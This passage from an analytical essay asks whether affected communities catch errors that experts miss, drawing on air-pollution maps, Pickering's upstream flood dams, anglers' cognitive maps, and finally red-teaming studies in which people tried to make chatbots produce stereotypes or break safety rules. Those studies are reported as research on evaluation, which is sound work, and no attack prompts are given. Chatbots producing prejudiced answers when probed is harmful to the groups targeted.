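Yearley and colleagues thought many of these comments were well founded, and council officials took them seriously, but the study did not test them. Measuring exhaust from buses on different routes could have settled one argument, and visiting factories unannounced could have settled another. Air measurements could not have shown whether the council would act on its own results. The criticisms also came from a mixed group that included some professionals, so it is hard to say how much the residents added. Yearley (2006), in *Bridging the Science*, later described the Sheffield study as a form of extended peer review, similar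 to the extended peer community that Funtowicz and Ravetz had proposed.

Most of the Sheffield comments were not linked to a place, which made them hard to compare with a map. For a second study, the researchers asked people in Sheffield, Bristol and York to draw their own maps. In Bristol they approached a cycling campaign and three community associations in areas likely to have bad air. Each group met twice, first to discuss pollution and the council's model, and then to mark problems on a large map in whatever way they liked. The researchers turned the drawings into digital maps, using recordings to interpret the marks, and usually showed people the results so they could correct them.

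The maps from Bristol largely agreed with the official one, and people tended to mark the same worst areas as the model. The clearest difference came from the cyclists, who thought the roads on the western side of the city centre were more polluted than the model suggested. They may have been right about the air they breathed, since they spent time there stuck in traffic on a one-way system, or the model may have had a quirk. Yearley and colleagues could not tell which, because nobody knew how polluted the air was at every point in the city.

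They took the broad agreement as a reason to trust the residents' maps, and said they would have doubted the residents had there been little. Agreement is a fair test of whether people are making things up, but it can't show that they found errors in the official map. If that map wrongly shows a polluted street as clean, residents who mark the street as polluted will look less reliable than those who miss the mistake. Both maps could also be wrong in the same way, for example if the model and the residents both relied too heavily on where traffic was busiest. And the maps didn't measure quite the same thing. The official map for Bristol showed nitrogen dioxide, a gas from traffic and other burning, whereas people often counted noise, smells and dust as bad air.

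York came closer to a real test because council officers used residents' maps to choose sites for additional monitors where the maps differed from the model. This was a good use of local knowledge because readings from those sites could have shown which was right. Yearley and colleagues report no readings from them, however, so the case doesn't establish whether the residents had found a real error in the model or raised a false alarm.

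The council also sent residents a postal questionnaire with three possible boundaries for its management area. A clear majority chose the one based on a map that combined the citizen groups' work, and the council adopted it. In Bristol, the maps were finished only after the council had chosen its area.

A vote is a reasonable way to choose a boundary, though it cannot show where the air is worst. Being inside the area should bring action on traffic, but it may also put off home buyers. The model was never precise enough to settle the boundary house by house. York's officials seemed glad that the public had taken responsibility for deciding who was inside it. Their technical staff were also content, because the winning map fitted well with two years of the council's own monitoring and modelling. That close fit also suggests that the residents had probably not uncovered a large mistake.

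### Small dams above Pickering

Pickering lies below the North York Moors and flooded four times between 1999 and 2007. In 2001 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, applied for permission to build flood walls through the town. *Making Space for People* (Ryedale Flood Research Group, 2008) reports that local people objected that the walls would spoil the town's appearance and increase the risk to some properties, and that the Agency had consulted too little. The Agency withdrew the plan and hired consultants, who compared eight options in 2003 and found that only walls would reduce the risk enough. But according to *Pickering and the flood that didn't happen* (Lotherington, 2016), a wall would have cost £20 million and protected too few properties to justify the price under government funding rules.

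The consultants used the standard two-step method. One model estimated how much water would reach the river in storms of different sizes, and another estimated how far the river would then spread. The first model treated the land upstream as a single unit. It could represent a large reservoir, but it was poorly suited to testing many small dams in different valleys.

The two flood modellers on the university team, rather than residents, identified this weakness. According to *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011), they had criticised the method for restricting the solutions people could explore. By July 2007, two months before the first meeting with residents, they had planned a different model. Pickering appealed to them partly because walls were too expensive, which had left the town without a solution.

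The team had put up notices asking for local people interested in flooding, and two weeks later, in June 2007, the town flooded again. Eight residents joined the researchers to form the Ryedale Flood Research Group, which held six main meetings over about twelve months. At the first meeting, residents wanted to know whether the researchers had any connection with the Environment Agency. A local activist outside the group told the team that the Agency "cannot be trusted".

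The researchers explained that a research programme funded them and that they had no formal link to the Agency. They still needed the Agency's data, and Defra, the government department responsible for flood policy, partly funded the programme. Even so, their separation from the Agency seems to have been essential, because Landström and colleagues believed that residents would not have accepted them as partners without it.

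At the second meeting, the group used residents' memories to correct the Agency's flood maps and marked places where they might hold water back. The two ideas that stood out were to build small, cheap dams upstream and to clear plants and silt from the rivers.

The modellers' planned program couldn't represent small dams. They had also written a simple tool to help explain the river to the group, and they developed this into a new model. It divided the landscape into a grid of cells, each with a height. A user chose a spot on the river and raised the cells across the valley to form a dam, and the model calculated how much water would collect behind it. Each dam let the river through up to a certain flow and stored the rest. The model assumed soaked ground and rainfall like that of June 2007. At the third meeting, residents tried out dams of different heights on laptops. Afterwards the modellers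 dropped their original program.

The residents improved the choice of sites. One pointed out that a particular tributary hardly mattered and that most of the water came down another, from Lockton. This was useful because earlier studies had tested a large structure on a tributary that contributed little to flooding in the town. Residents also knew which farmland could be flooded for two or three days without much harm.

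The residents' most specific correction came in May 2008. Some of the earlier consultants' reports seemed to contradict the new model's assumptions about the size of the 2007 flood, and the modellers briefly lost confidence in their work. Residents resolved these doubts by explaining that a farmer had altered the stretch of river used for the estimates, which a visiting expert could easily have missed. But the explanation also let the group keep a model it liked, and Landström and colleagues do not describe an independent check of the explanation.

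The group tested its idea about river clearance with a standard program from the US Army Corps of Engineers. One resident had filmed the overgrown banks, and others took photographs that helped the group estimate how much the plants slowed the water. In the simulations, plants and silt could add significantly to local flooding. This supported the residents' complaint about cuts in river maintenance, although the result came from a model and not from measurements of a flood.

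When the group showed the dam model to about 200 visitors in October 2008, no one had validated it in the conventional way either. Group members had their own doubts, asking what would happen if a dam burst and whether delaying the water from one valley might make it arrive at the same time as the flood from another. Most members still thought the dams might reduce flooding, and the group agreed that the idea deserved further study.

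#### Cheaper than the consultants?

The group calculated that its research had cost less than £110,000, and compared this with the more than £750,000 already spent on studying flood options in and around Pickering. This comparison favours the group. The larger figure comes from local press reports and covers several years' work, and the group could build on earlier studies and data that others had paid to collect. Its own figure probably leaves out the many evenings that residents gave up.

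There is better evidence that the work saved money later. The University of Oxford's *Engaging communities in flood risk science and management* quotes the Environment Agency's catchment manager as saying that the model and the dam sites the group had identified brought "significant cost savings" to the later scheme. The manager also credited the group with improving the Agency's relationship with the town. The scheme itself needed much more money, and Ryedale District Council approved £800,000 for upstream storage in 2010.

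The partners eventually built a larger and more varied scheme than the group had planned. Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* lists a large flood storage area, 167 leaky wooden dams, 187 heather-bale dams, two timber barriers and 44 hectares of new woodland. According to Forest Research, the annual chance of a flood in the town fell from 25% to less than 4%.

#### The storm of December 2015

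Over Christmas 2015, floods hit large parts of northern England, including York, but Pickering stayed dry. A newspaper article crediting the scheme spread widely online. Within days, the Freshwater Habitats Trust's *‘Working with nature’ didn’t save Pickering from the floods* (2016) offered a simpler explanation, that it hadn't rained much there. The journalist replied with rainfall figures from a closer weather station. These covered the days in question rather than the whole month, and were well above average.

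Hydrologists had to estimate whether Pickering would have flooded without the scheme, using local rain gauges and comparing the storm with earlier ones. They could not simply compare the town with York, which had a different amount of rain. A government press release, *Slowing the Flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding*, reported the results in April 2016. About 50 mm of rain had fallen in 36 hours. The scheme had reduced the peak flow by an estimated 15–20%, which kept water out of several homes and the town museum.

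About half of the reduction came from the large storage area, which the press release classes as conventional flood storage. The other half, roughly 8–10% of the peak, came from the upstream measures combined, including small dams, new trees and changes to farmland and moorland. The estimate does not isolate the effect of the small dams, so it is weak evidence about the group's model.

The analysts also worked for the partnership that ran the scheme. Nick Odoni, who had written the dam model, argued in a comment on the website of NAEE, an environmental education association, that the main storage area had certainly saved the town from serious flooding. He cited photographs of water backing up behind it hours before the peak. This is useful evidence about the storage area, though Odoni was not a neutral judge.

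The partnership's chairman was more careful than some of the newspapers, saying the storm had not fully tested the measures and that they would not be enough for rainfall like that of 2007. A councillor from nearby Norton agreed that the scheme had worked but thought Pickering still needed a wall. Lotherington points out that the wall was never going to get funding. The town's only realistic alternative to the dams may have been no scheme at all, which would have been worse than one that stops moderate floods.

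### Why these cases reached print

People who took part in the work wrote most of these accounts. Landström and colleagues ran the Pickering group, and Yearley and colleagues organised the mapping. George worked for the borough that had taken over the whale census. Participants know details that an outsider would miss, such as the farmer's changes to the river, but they also have reasons to remember what went well.

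The Pickering project had a second group, in the Uck valley in Sussex, which used the same approach. The University of Oxford's account says that the greatest impact so far came from Ryedale, the district that includes Pickering, and describes few results from Sussex. This isn't dishonest, because the account was written for a national assessment that asked what university research had achieved, but a reader who knows only about Pickering has heard about the more successful of two attempts.

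This kind of selection can badly distort a collection of case histories. Suppose residents check 100 models and find a serious error in ten. If researchers write up all ten of those cases but only one in ten of the other 90, they will publish 19 cases, and residents will have found a serious error in more than half of them. Someone who read all 19 would think residents find serious errors about five times as often as they do.

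Selection can also hide false alarms within a case. North Slope Borough lists several other things whalers told scientists that surveys later confirmed, such as that bowheads pass Barrow in three waves and that some spend the summer nearby, but it lists no claims that turned out to be wrong. Huntington, who had some involvement in the whale work, warns that traditional knowledge is sometimes wrong, as science is, and that accepting it without question is as foolish as rejecting it without question.

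The whale count shows that expert evaluation can miss mistakes that matter. An international body had relied on an estimate that was much too low, local people had identified two reasons for the error, and instruments confirmed both. One well-checked case is enough to establish this, even if researchers were selective about which cases they wrote up. Pickering shows that residents can help experts consider a solution that their usual model handles badly. The air-quality studies show that residents can produce a map detailed enough to test, but not whether it was more accurate than the council's.

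None of the three cases shows whether affected people were the best people to ask. A few more biologists on the pack ice might have seen the same whales, and another engineer might have questioned the reservoir's location. To find out how often affected people catch what experts miss, researchers would have to choose the models before anyone knew how the checks would turn out. They would also have to record every objection, including those that measurements later proved wrong.

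## Studies that compare local judgement with scientific models

Several fisheries researchers have put the same questions to dozens or hundreds of local people and scored all the answers, including the bad ones. This removes much of the selection bias that makes case histories hard to trust. But nobody has good measurements of most fish populations to score the answers against, so the researchers have usually compared local people's answers with those of scientists or other local people.

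### Cause and effect in a diagram

Some of these studies use fuzzy cognitive maps, which are diagrams of what a person thinks causes what. An angler might write down "spawning grounds", "cormorants" and "young pike" and draw arrows between them, each with a weight from −1 to +1. A weight of +0.8 from spawning grounds to young pike means more spawning grounds would lead to many more young pike, while −0.3 from cormorants to young pike means more cormorants would lead to slightly fewer.

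A computer can use the map to make predictions. It gives every item a value and keeps recalculating the values until they settle:

new value of an item = f(its old value + the sum of [value of each cause × weight of its arrow])

The function f keeps the result within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. To see what would happen if fishing increased, the researcher fixes fishing at a high value, runs the calculation again and compares the two results. The map can predict that pike would decline, but not by how much.

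Researchers combine people's maps by averaging the weights given to each arrow. In the pike and striped bass studies described below, the average for an arrow includes only the people who drew it. If two anglers give an arrow weights of 0.4 and 0.8 and eight others leave it out, its average is 0.6, not 0.12. A belief that few people hold can therefore look as strong as one that everybody shares.

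People in different jobs seem to draw different maps. In *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?*, Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021) compared the maps of 33 people concerned with cod in the western Baltic, including fishers, tourism representatives, fisheries managers and scientists. Groups with a wider mix of roles also had a wider mix of maps. These differences could make a second group of testers useful, but they may also mean that one group's maps are worse.

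### Larger crowds and the scientists' map

German angling clubs own or lease fishing rights and make many of their own decisions, such as whether to add young fish to a lake. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, combined 218 people's maps of what affects pike, a predatory fish, and compared the result with the average map of 17 fisheries scientists. Aminpour Mohammadabadi's (2020) dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*, which reprints the study, reports that the 218 people were 135 ordinary anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers, who look after the clubs' waters. They all received the same set of cards naming the main factors and could add their own.

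About 70% of the strong arrows on either the crowd's map or the scientists' map were on both. This overlap was 53–63% for each of the three groups separately and about 30% for randomly generated maps. By the scientists' standard, ordinary anglers gave too much importance to fishing pressure, and both kinds of manager gave too much to habitat.

More people did not always help. When the researchers averaged everyone's maps in one step, large samples of people agreed with the scientists less well than smaller samples did. The problem went away when they averaged each of the three groups separately and then combined the three results. They tried several ways of doing this and gave each a score, where 1 would be a perfect match with the scientists:

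| How the researchers combined the 218 maps | Score |
|---|---|
| All in one step | 0.36 |
| Mean of the three groups' maps | 0.56 |
| Weighted mean, with fisheries managers counting most | 0.59 |
| Geometric mean of the three groups' maps | 0.62 |
| Median of the three groups' maps | 0.65 |

The researchers' explanation is that people who fish together pick up the same mistaken beliefs, and that averaging more of their maps reinforces the mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not measure who had influenced whom. The group sizes could explain much of the improvement. Ordinary anglers drew more than 60% of the maps, so the one-step average mostly reflected their views. Averaging by group gave the 31 fisheries managers as much weight as the 135 anglers. Of the managers, 85% had taken a course in fisheries management, compared with 7% of the anglers. Equal weighting alone accounts for about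 two-thirds of the gain, from 0.36 to 0.56.

The averaging rule may also have contributed. A larger crowd contains more people with unusual ideas, and the one-step average counts each unusual arrow at full strength. The scientists' map came from only 17 people, so it may have looked more like a small crowd's map simply because there were fewer people to add such arrows.

A second experiment used raters instead of a reference map. In *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021) studied striped bass in Massachusetts. According to the earlier version in the dissertation, the researchers invited randomly chosen people from their contact lists, and 32 people drew maps online. Every map had to include five items, such as water temperature and commercial fishing, but participants chose the rest.

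Eight fisheries experts then rated four combined maps without knowing who had made them. This strengthens the study, since an expert who knew a map came from commercial fishers might have marked it down. The experts judged how well each map showed causes and effects, and how believable its predictions were in six situations, such as warmer water, higher fish prices and more poaching.

| Combined map | Causes and effects | Predictions |
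|---|---|---|
| 11 commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |
| 13 recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| 8 fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| All three groups | 65% | 75% |

These percentages are average ratings on a seven-point scale, converted to make them easier to compare. They do not mean that 75% of the predictions came true. The experts also thought that about 20% of the joint map was wrong, either because an item did not belong there or because an important one was missing. For the separate groups, the figure was between 32% and 55%.

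The joint map was the median of the three groups' maps, which makes it a poor tool for finding what experts miss. If only one group draws an arrow, its three weights are something like 0, 0 and 0.7, so the median is 0 and the arrow disappears. This removes one group's mistakes, but also anything that only one group knows. For example, if commercial fishers alone had noticed bass leaving an area whenever dredging began, the joint map would leave this out. Someone looking for faults in a model should keep the arrows that only one group drew and check them.

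### What fishers know and what they have to guess

Bevilacqua, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *More than Anecdotes*, asked which facts fishers could supply for a scientific model. They built two models of the food web off Baía Formosa, a fishing community in north-eastern Brazil. One used scientific literature, and the other used interviews with 23 fishers wherever possible. The researchers chose experienced fishers with large catches and asked about the ten species they landed most. In a second round, each fisher saw a summary of the others' answers and could change his own.

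The fishers gave usable figures for the largest and the most typical weight of each species. They also knew a lot about what the fish ate, partly from cleaning them, although Bevilacqua and colleagues warn that fishers may list their own bait as natural food. They could not say how long the fish lived, how large the stocks were or how much they caught in a year, even when the researchers gave them corn seeds to represent the amounts. Their estimates of how much the fish ate were more than 100 times too high. These estimates implied that some predators ate three times their own weight every day, so the researchers left the estimates out of the model.

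Total production, the weight of new living matter each year, was very similar in the two finished models, at 4,422 tonnes per square kilometre in the fishers' model and 4,460 in the scientific one. These totals could hardly have differed much, because about 85% of the production came from seaweed and plankton that grow by photosynthesis, for which the two models used almost the same numbers. The ten fish species contributed well under 1%.

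The models sometimes differed sharply where the fishers' answers had more influence. For Spanish mackerel, the production rate in the scientific model was more than three times that in the fishers' model. The fishers' model also had about 25 times as much material cycling through the food web, which Bevilacqua and colleagues attributed to the different diets. Sharks and other large predators had a leading role in the ecosystem in the fishers' model, whereas small invertebrates had one in the scientific model. The researchers thought it would be difficult or impossible to tell which model was right with their data.

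*Stakeholder diversity matters* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2025) used a survey in which 210 anglers and fishing guides in South Florida rated the quality of bonefish fishing from memory, on a scale of 1 to 5, for up to seven dates between 1975 and 2015. There were no formal data on the stock to check the ratings against, so the researchers treated the average of all 210 people as the true answer. Random samples of 66 people differed from it by about 3% on average, and samples of 20 by about 7%. The least experienced anglers differed by 18%. The researchers concluded that a small group does as well as a large one if it is diverse enough, which would make such surveys much cheaper.

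The test favours mixed groups, however, because a random sample of a crowd usually resembles the crowd, whether or not the crowd is right. Even so, the 47 anglers with 20 years' experience differed from the crowd by only 1.4%, less than any of the mixed samples did on average.

Tournament records provide one of the few outside checks on the anglers' judgement. Only anglers with about ten years' experience or less thought that fishing had improved between 2010 and 2015, and the records show the same improvement. Yet this group, the least experienced, had scored worst against the crowd. Older anglers may have been comparing 2015 with a few very good days in the 1970s. Beginners can also be misled, because they may never have known how good the fishing used to be, and their catches may rise simply because they are learning.

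Jones and colleagues also describe a study by Gray and colleagues that compared local estimates with measurements. Thirty-three members of angling clubs estimated the size distribution of their fish population, and their combined estimate was close to the measured one. This is good evidence that a small group can estimate something its members see regularly. It does not show whether the anglers did better than 33 scientists would have.

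### Commenting on a finished model

People can also criticise a model without producing their own figures. Millington, Demeritt and Romero-Calcerrada (2011), in *Participatory evaluation of agent-based land-use models*, interviewed seven people near Madrid, including landowners, local officials and staff of farming co-operatives. The paper's model simulated individual farmers deciding what to do with their land. "Commercial" farmers tried to make as much money as possible, and "traditional" ones kept farming for cultural reasons.

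Each interview took about an hour. The interviewees first sketched how they expected the land to change by 2026, then saw the model's maps for five possible futures, and only then learned how the model worked. They generally found the maps realistic, and they accepted the model's two types of farmer as a reasonable simplification. But their sketches were too rough to compare in detail with the model's maps. The modellers had interviewed three of the seven interviewees while building the model, so those three may have recognised their own advice in it.

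Their objections to the model's rules were more informative than their approval. All seven wanted the model to include the growth of towns, which was pushing up land prices. Most wanted more detail on markets and farm subsidies. Several rejected the rule that made distant fields less profitable, and one pointed out that no field was more than 7 km from town. The modellers had based this rule on earlier research, and they could not have learned from land-use maps alone how local farmers thought about distance.

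Some interviewees confused the model's rules with the settings for each scenario. When they saw the five maps, they picked one as "right" because it assumed the economic future they expected, such as falling farm profits. The modellers learned from this what the interviewees thought about the Spanish economy, but very little about whether simulated farmers reacted to it sensibly. A model with bad rules could pass such a test if one of its scenarios sounded likely. Millington and colleagues advised modellers to make sure people understand the difference between rules and settings before relying on their verdict.

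They also suggested a way to test the complaint about distance, which is better than simply accepting it. The modellers would remove the distance rules and compare the new results with what had happened on the land. If the model still matched, the rules were unnecessary; if not, the modellers would go back to local people and ask which kinds of distance mattered.

### When scientists supply the right answers

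Scoring local people against scientists has the same weakness as comparing Bristol residents' maps with the official one, because people lose marks for being right where the experts are wrong. Suppose ten things affect the pike in a lake. Scientists list eight of them, plus one thing that has no effect. Anglers list six of the scientists' eight correct answers, the scientists' mistake, one real cause the scientists missed, and one mistake of their own.

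Checked against the scientists' list, the anglers have seven right answers and two false alarms. Measurements in the lake would give the same totals, but the mistake the anglers share with the scientists would change from right to wrong, and the anglers' discovery would change from wrong to right. Checking only against the scientists' list would therefore miss the one answer that made it worth asking the anglers.

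The German anglers' map matched the scientists' map far better than random maps did, so the anglers clearly knew something about pike. Some of this knowledge may have come from training, because anglers in Germany must take a 30-hour course that includes aquatic ecology before they get a licence. But the study cannot show how many correct arrows only one group found. About 30% of the strong arrows appeared on only one of the two maps, and these could be the anglers' mistakes, the scientists' mistakes or some of each.

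In the pike study, Aminpour and colleagues accepted that the scientists' map might not represent the best available science, but argued that their comparison was still sound because any flaw in the map affected all the groups equally. That would not be true if one group shared the flaw, because the shared error would raise its score. The headline of Michigan State University's press release about the study, *Fishing communities can model ecosystems as accurately as scientific experts*, makes a much stronger claim than the comparison can support.

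Blinded ratings have a similar weakness, since an expert who has never heard of a real effect will probably mark it as an error. The published version of the striped bass study added a comparison with a fisheries management model, but that is also a scientific model. A different panel of experts might also have ranked the striped bass maps differently. *Integrating Expert Perceptions into Food Web Conservation and Management* reports that scientific, local and traditional experts on Pacific herring in western Canada drew markedly different food webs.

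A better study would work like the hypothetical flood-map check, with local people and scientists separately listing a model's errors before anyone takes measurements. The people taking measurements would then check every place on either list without knowing who had reported it. They would also measure a random sample of the places nobody had reported. Without that sample, the study could show which reports were correct, but researchers could only roughly estimate how many errors both groups had missed, using the overlap between the lists. If a second team of scientists also listed errors separately, researchers could see whether the local people had found more than extra experts would have.

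The hydrophones at Point Barrow provided independent measurements, but nobody had asked the whalers and the scientists for separate lists beforehand. The pike researchers may have come close to running a better test. *A long road to shared understanding* (Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues) reports that they collected the anglers' maps in 2010 for a project in which anglers and scientists would run field experiments together, then put the maps aside when plans changed. In an experiment of that kind, researchers could ask both groups to predict what would happen, add young pike to some lakes but not others, and count the fish a few years later.

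## Experiments on who recognises harmful AI output

Someone who tests a chatbot for prejudice has to make it produce harmful answers and then recognise them as harmful. The people those answers are about might be better than outsiders at both tasks, one or neither. Researchers have begun to study this by varying who tests the chatbot and who rates its answers. They mostly compare one group's ratings with another's, because there is no independent measure of how degrading an answer is.

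### Looking for prejudice against yourself

*Jibangdae* is a derogatory Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area. Many South Koreans assume that their students are less able, and graduates can face discrimination in hiring and dating. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, researchers asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to spend 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice. Sixteen of them tested ChatGPT, and the other four tested Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity.

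They made 82 attempts and judged 52 (63%) successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear. They also decided what counted as success. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether graduates of Seoul's most prestigious universities would have obtained the same answers or seen anything wrong with them.

The researchers classified the behaviour that participants had marked as harmful, counting 139 instances in 81 answers. In 35 of these instances, the chatbot assumed that regional universities or their students were inferior. In 25 it imitated insults people hear in real life, and in 17 it added prejudices that the participant had not mentioned. In another 27 it described existing inequalities as facts of life without criticising them.

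Those 27 answers are hard to classify. An answer that tells graduates what prejudice to expect from employers may be accurate and even useful. Participants tended to call such answers harmful when the answers presented discrimination as something each graduate must overcome alone. Some participants were unsure how to judge statistics that hurt but seemed true, and many tried to set their feelings aside. If outsiders had judged these answers acceptable, nobody could say whether they had missed failures or avoided false alarms.

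The evidence for benefits comes from interviews. Participants said that their experience of discrimination helped them ask deeper questions, and that they had learned how easily a chatbot can turn prejudiced. Most would take part again, and 14 of the 20 wanted more than 45 minutes. Questionnaires before and after the task measured the strain:

| Measure | Change | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
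| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | |

The effect size here is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The fall in regard for the group is the weakest of the four results. It barely passed the usual test for statistical significance, and the researchers ran about ten such tests.

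Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. They described a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their achievements no longer counted. Some took the chatbot's insults to be what other people secretly think. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. Succeeding at the task could make people feel both proud and hurt. When the chatbot refused, some testers felt both disappointed and comforted. The researchers suggest treating safe answers as achievements as well, so that testers are not rewarded only for finding what hurts them.

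The strain might be worse for other members of the group, because the researchers turned away seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma. But they also deliberately chose people whom the stereotype had already hurt, which may have made the strain greater than it would be for others. A counselling psychologist watched for distress during the sessions, and no participant reported lasting problems, but nobody measured their distress again later. Some of the distress may also have come from reading abusive text for 45 minutes, whoever the abuse was about. A comparison group that tested for prejudice against somebody else would have helped to separate this from the effect of reading abuse about one's own group.

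### Members and outsiders attack the same model

Two years earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had compared members of targeted groups with outsiders, which the Korean study did not do. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how 225 people in the United States tried to make an unnamed language model break its safety rules, in 8,360 conversations. When the aim was to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women, members of that group made half of the attempts and outsiders made the other half. Other people then rated the conversations. These raters usually belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers added some outsiders for comparison.

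| | Members | Outsiders | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the intended rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Raters who said the hate speech rule was broken | 50% | 41% | <0.01 |
| Raters who said the stereotype rule was broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if members and outsiders did not really differ. By that standard, members were no better than outsiders at making the model fail. They flagged more hate speech but were not clearly more likely to flag stereotypes, where subtle knowledge of a group might seem most useful.

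The attack results count successful attacks rather than distinct failures, and ten successful attacks may all produce the same stereotype. Members and outsiders could therefore succeed equally often and still find different failures. Researchers do not yet seem to have had members and outsiders test the same system separately and then counted the confirmed failures that only one group found. The Korean researchers call for a direct comparison of the two groups.

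The rating results are also limited because they mostly compare group members' and outsiders' ratings of different conversations. Only 17% of the conversations about particular groups had raters from both groups, while members alone rated 59% and outsiders alone rated 24%. The researchers also had no set of conversations known to be harmless. Members chose "definitely broken" more often and "definitely not broken" less often, which could reflect either better recognition of harm or a lower threshold for calling a conversation broken.

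The raters' written reasons suggest that the two groups also looked for different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as praise that assumes everyone in a group is alike. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and were more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. These differences may not hold generally, since the Korean participants, all insiders, often condemned answers that failed to challenge prejudice.

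### Seeing more harm or judging it worse

An experiment that includes both harmful and harmless material can better show whether a group recognises harm more accurately or just has a lower threshold for calling something harmful. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments, of which 175 were ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 were not. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States to score up to ten comments each for ableism on a ten-point scale.

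| | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled raters | 6.19 | 2.25 |

Only one of the disabled raters' two averages was higher, so a general tendency to give higher scores does not easily explain the gap. The effect was small to moderate (r = 0.29). We cannot tell from an average whether non-disabled people missed the prejudice in some comments or noticed it and thought it less serious, but their average of 6.19 suggests that they noticed a good deal of it.

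The harmless comments were also easy. One complained that Reddit is toxic, and another mentioned a heart condition that made it impossible to wear a mask. A better test would include more comments that sound ableist but aren't. At least one did, a comment in capital letters explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave it 1.33, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of four language models that rated the same comments, gave it 6.6. Developers who replace human raters with a model could get similar false alarms, although newer models may do better.

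The choice of ableist comments may also have favoured the disabled raters. Phutane and colleagues found many of these comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained about ableism, which would be less likely to find remarks that disabled people tend to overlook.

Members of a group do not always report more harm than outsiders. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States rated 6,822 posts, mostly machine-written, about eight groups including Muslims, women and Latinos. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and in most of these cases the outsiders called the post toxic. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

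Suvarna and colleagues use "amplified harm" for cases where outsiders object and members do not, and they treat the members' rating as correct. This makes every extra objection from an outsider a false alarm by definition, so the results can't show which group recognises harm better. The rule may still be sensible for moderating a website.

The figure of 27.5% also needs a baseline. Agreement among raters was between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If about 40% of posts are toxic and each panel of three decides by majority, two panels from the same group would disagree on roughly 18–26% of posts at those levels of agreement. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from differences between individuals. Chance does not so easily explain why outsiders were consistently harsher about some groups and more lenient about another.

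Ratings also depend on how much of the conversation raters see. When the researchers added a comment before and after each post, the two sides disagreed less about posts concerning Black and Asian people and more about posts concerning the other six groups. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes 100-point differences between the harm ratings people gave to requests with the same dangerous content in different words. A gap between two groups of raters may partly depend on the phrases the researchers chose.

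### A mixed public and trained raters

AI companies often employ professional raters trained to apply a written safety policy. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, compared five such raters per image with a much more varied group of about 630 people, using 1,000 AI-generated images and their text prompts. It reports that for about 25% of the images, most of the trained raters judged the image safe while the larger group rated it unsafe. Most of the disagreements were about stereotypes and other bias.

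The two groups answered different questions, so this is weaker evidence that trained raters miss failures than it appears. The trained raters chose between safe, unsafe and unsure. The public rated how harmful an image was to themselves and how harmful it would be to others, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores. The researchers also favoured images on which trained raters had disagreed with each other or with the person who first reported the image. Ordinary images would probably cause fewer disputes.

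The pattern varied with the material. The trained raters objected to some violent images that the public accepted, and in an earlier study of written conversations, the experts leaned more towards "unsafe". A varied public therefore doesn't always object more readily than professionals do. It may object to things the policy leaves out and also tolerate some that the policy forbids.

Raters scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. For harm to themselves, Black raters gave an average of 1.20, compared with 0.77 for White raters. For harm to others, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, so the gap was about half as large. White raters apparently recognised some harm that did not affect them. Similarly, *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that White raters' scores for harm to themselves and to others were further apart than those of non-White raters. Evaluators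 who ask only "How harmful is this to you?" could mistake a difference in who is harmed for a difference in who can recognise the harm.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, later used the same images to estimate how often the choice of raters would change the verdict. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everybody else. Black, South Asian and Latino raters would each flag 24–28 of the 450 images in the bias category, or about 6%, that the others would pass. Women would flag 9–14 more images than men in each category, and would also flag most of the images that men flagged. This pattern is consistent with women having a lower threshold for flagging harm. If women and men were noticing different kinds of harm, each would flag more images that the other passed.

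The 2025 paper also reports "false negative" rates for the trained raters and two automatic safety filters, and all three had high rates for bias. It counts an image as a false negative if the raters or filter passed it but the public did not, which treats the public's opinion as ground truth. The researchers did not know the trained raters' age, sex or ethnicity, so they could not tell whether these raters differed from the public because of their training or their demographics.

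### Disagreement inside a community

People in the same demographic group often disagree. Overall agreement in the image study was only 0.24, and broad categories explained little of the variation. Women agreed with one another only about 4% more than with men, while Black raters aged 18–27 agreed with one another nearly 40% more than with everyone else. A company that recruits "women" as a community may get a less consistent view than one that recruits a narrower group.

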